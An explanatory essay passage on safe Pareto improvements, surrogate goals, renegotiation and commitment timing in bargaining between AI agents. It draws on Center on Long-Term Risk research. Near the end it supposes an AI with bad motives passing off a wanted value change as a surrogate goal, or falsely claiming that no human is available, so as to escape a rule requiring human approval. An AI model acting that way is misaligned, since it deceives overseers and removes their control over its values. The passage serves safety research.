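DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents lose nothing by adopting renegotiation if they are certain that others won't treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. An agent that meets a program that doesn't renegotiate does what it would have done anyway.

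The agents may still want different improvements. One assistant might propose the first slot to break the deadlock while the other proposes the second, which brings back the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. An agent can safely include outcomes that are no better for the other side than if it had given in completely, because these don't reward the other side for holding out. In the meeting example, both assistants can accept the third slot. In general, the result guarantees each agent at least the worst payoff it could get from any deal that wastes nothing.

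This guarantee is more useful when failed bargaining leads to destruction than when it leads only to deadlock. If two AIs are dividing 100 units, the worst such deal leaves an AI with nothing, which is also what it gets from an impasse. If failure would instead lead to a fight in which each AI lost 50 units, the guarantee would prevent that loss.

The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the agents choose their programs independently and that each can verify exactly how the other's program would have responded to different code. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also found that the published algorithm is flawed because it offers the fallback outcome even to an opponent that has become more aggressive. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's demands would probably fix this, but the Center's researchers have not yet confirmed it formally.

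Payments make improvements more common but harder to agree on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. When the players could also pay each other, games played on paper had improvements more often, and the improvements were larger. But payments also let each player gain at the other's expense, which gave the players more to argue about when choosing an improvement.

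### Making the change believable

These remedies rely on the same ability that makes threats dangerous. Bob's surrogate goal deflects nothing unless Alice believes that his agent has it.

Baumann notes that an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. The owner should therefore announce the goal before the agent adopts it, or build it in from the start. If the threatener doesn't believe the announcement, it threatens the original goal, and the owner is no worse off than without a surrogate goal, provided the agent still responds normally to threats against the original goal. By contrast, a target that has a policy of refusing to give in suffers the full harm if the threatener doesn't believe the policy.

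The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that a zero-knowledge proof could reveal an agent's surrogate goal without revealing how the agent will respond to a particular threat. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements using commitments that others can verify afterwards. Checking afterwards might avoid some of the difficulty of proving in advance what a complex program will do, but it can't undo damage a broken commitment has already caused.

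### Would cheaper conflict raise demands?

Agents may demand more if a clash would do less damage, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. Suppose an agent can have 50 units for certain or demand 60 and risk a clash. If it would lose 100 units in a clash, the higher demand is worthwhile only when the chance of a clash is below about 6%. If replacing the real clash with a simulated one reduced that loss to 10 units, the agent would accept a risk of up to 14%. Its counterpart might then refuse to take part in the simulation, because the agent would bargain harder.

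In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk replies that agents can make their participation conditional on demands staying the same, and describes two versions of this condition. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side joins the agreement. Under "foreknowledge independence", it also makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. An AI that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a less harmful conflict. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

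The order of decisions matters for surrogate goals. If Bob's agent adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain, it has something to lose when Alice threatens to burn money, so it has no reason to bargain recklessly. But if Bob sets the agent's bargaining policy himself, knowing that the threats will be harmless to him, he may make it too stubborn. Alice would then have a reason to return to threats that hurt him.

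These improvements are also measured against a particular default. Bob does better with a surrogate goal than with an ordinary agent, but if Alice would learn of his policy in time, he might do better still with an agent that never gave in. Oesterheld himself has raised this problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly answer it, because an agent can add renegotiation to whatever strategy it would otherwise have chosen, including refusing to yield.

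### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but doesn't consider this certain enough to rely on. An AI that hurries to commit before its rivals might bind itself to a demand that leaves no room for renegotiation. Timing may matter especially for surrogate goals, which arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

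A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. The exception would need careful limits, because an AI with bad motives could claim that a change it wanted was a surrogate goal, or that nobody was available to ask.

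The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to give AI developers a list of choices that could rule out these improvements later. Its researchers have found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. They are cautious about training models to avoid such mistakes, because a model that learned to put off every commitment might also put off those that would prevent a conflict.
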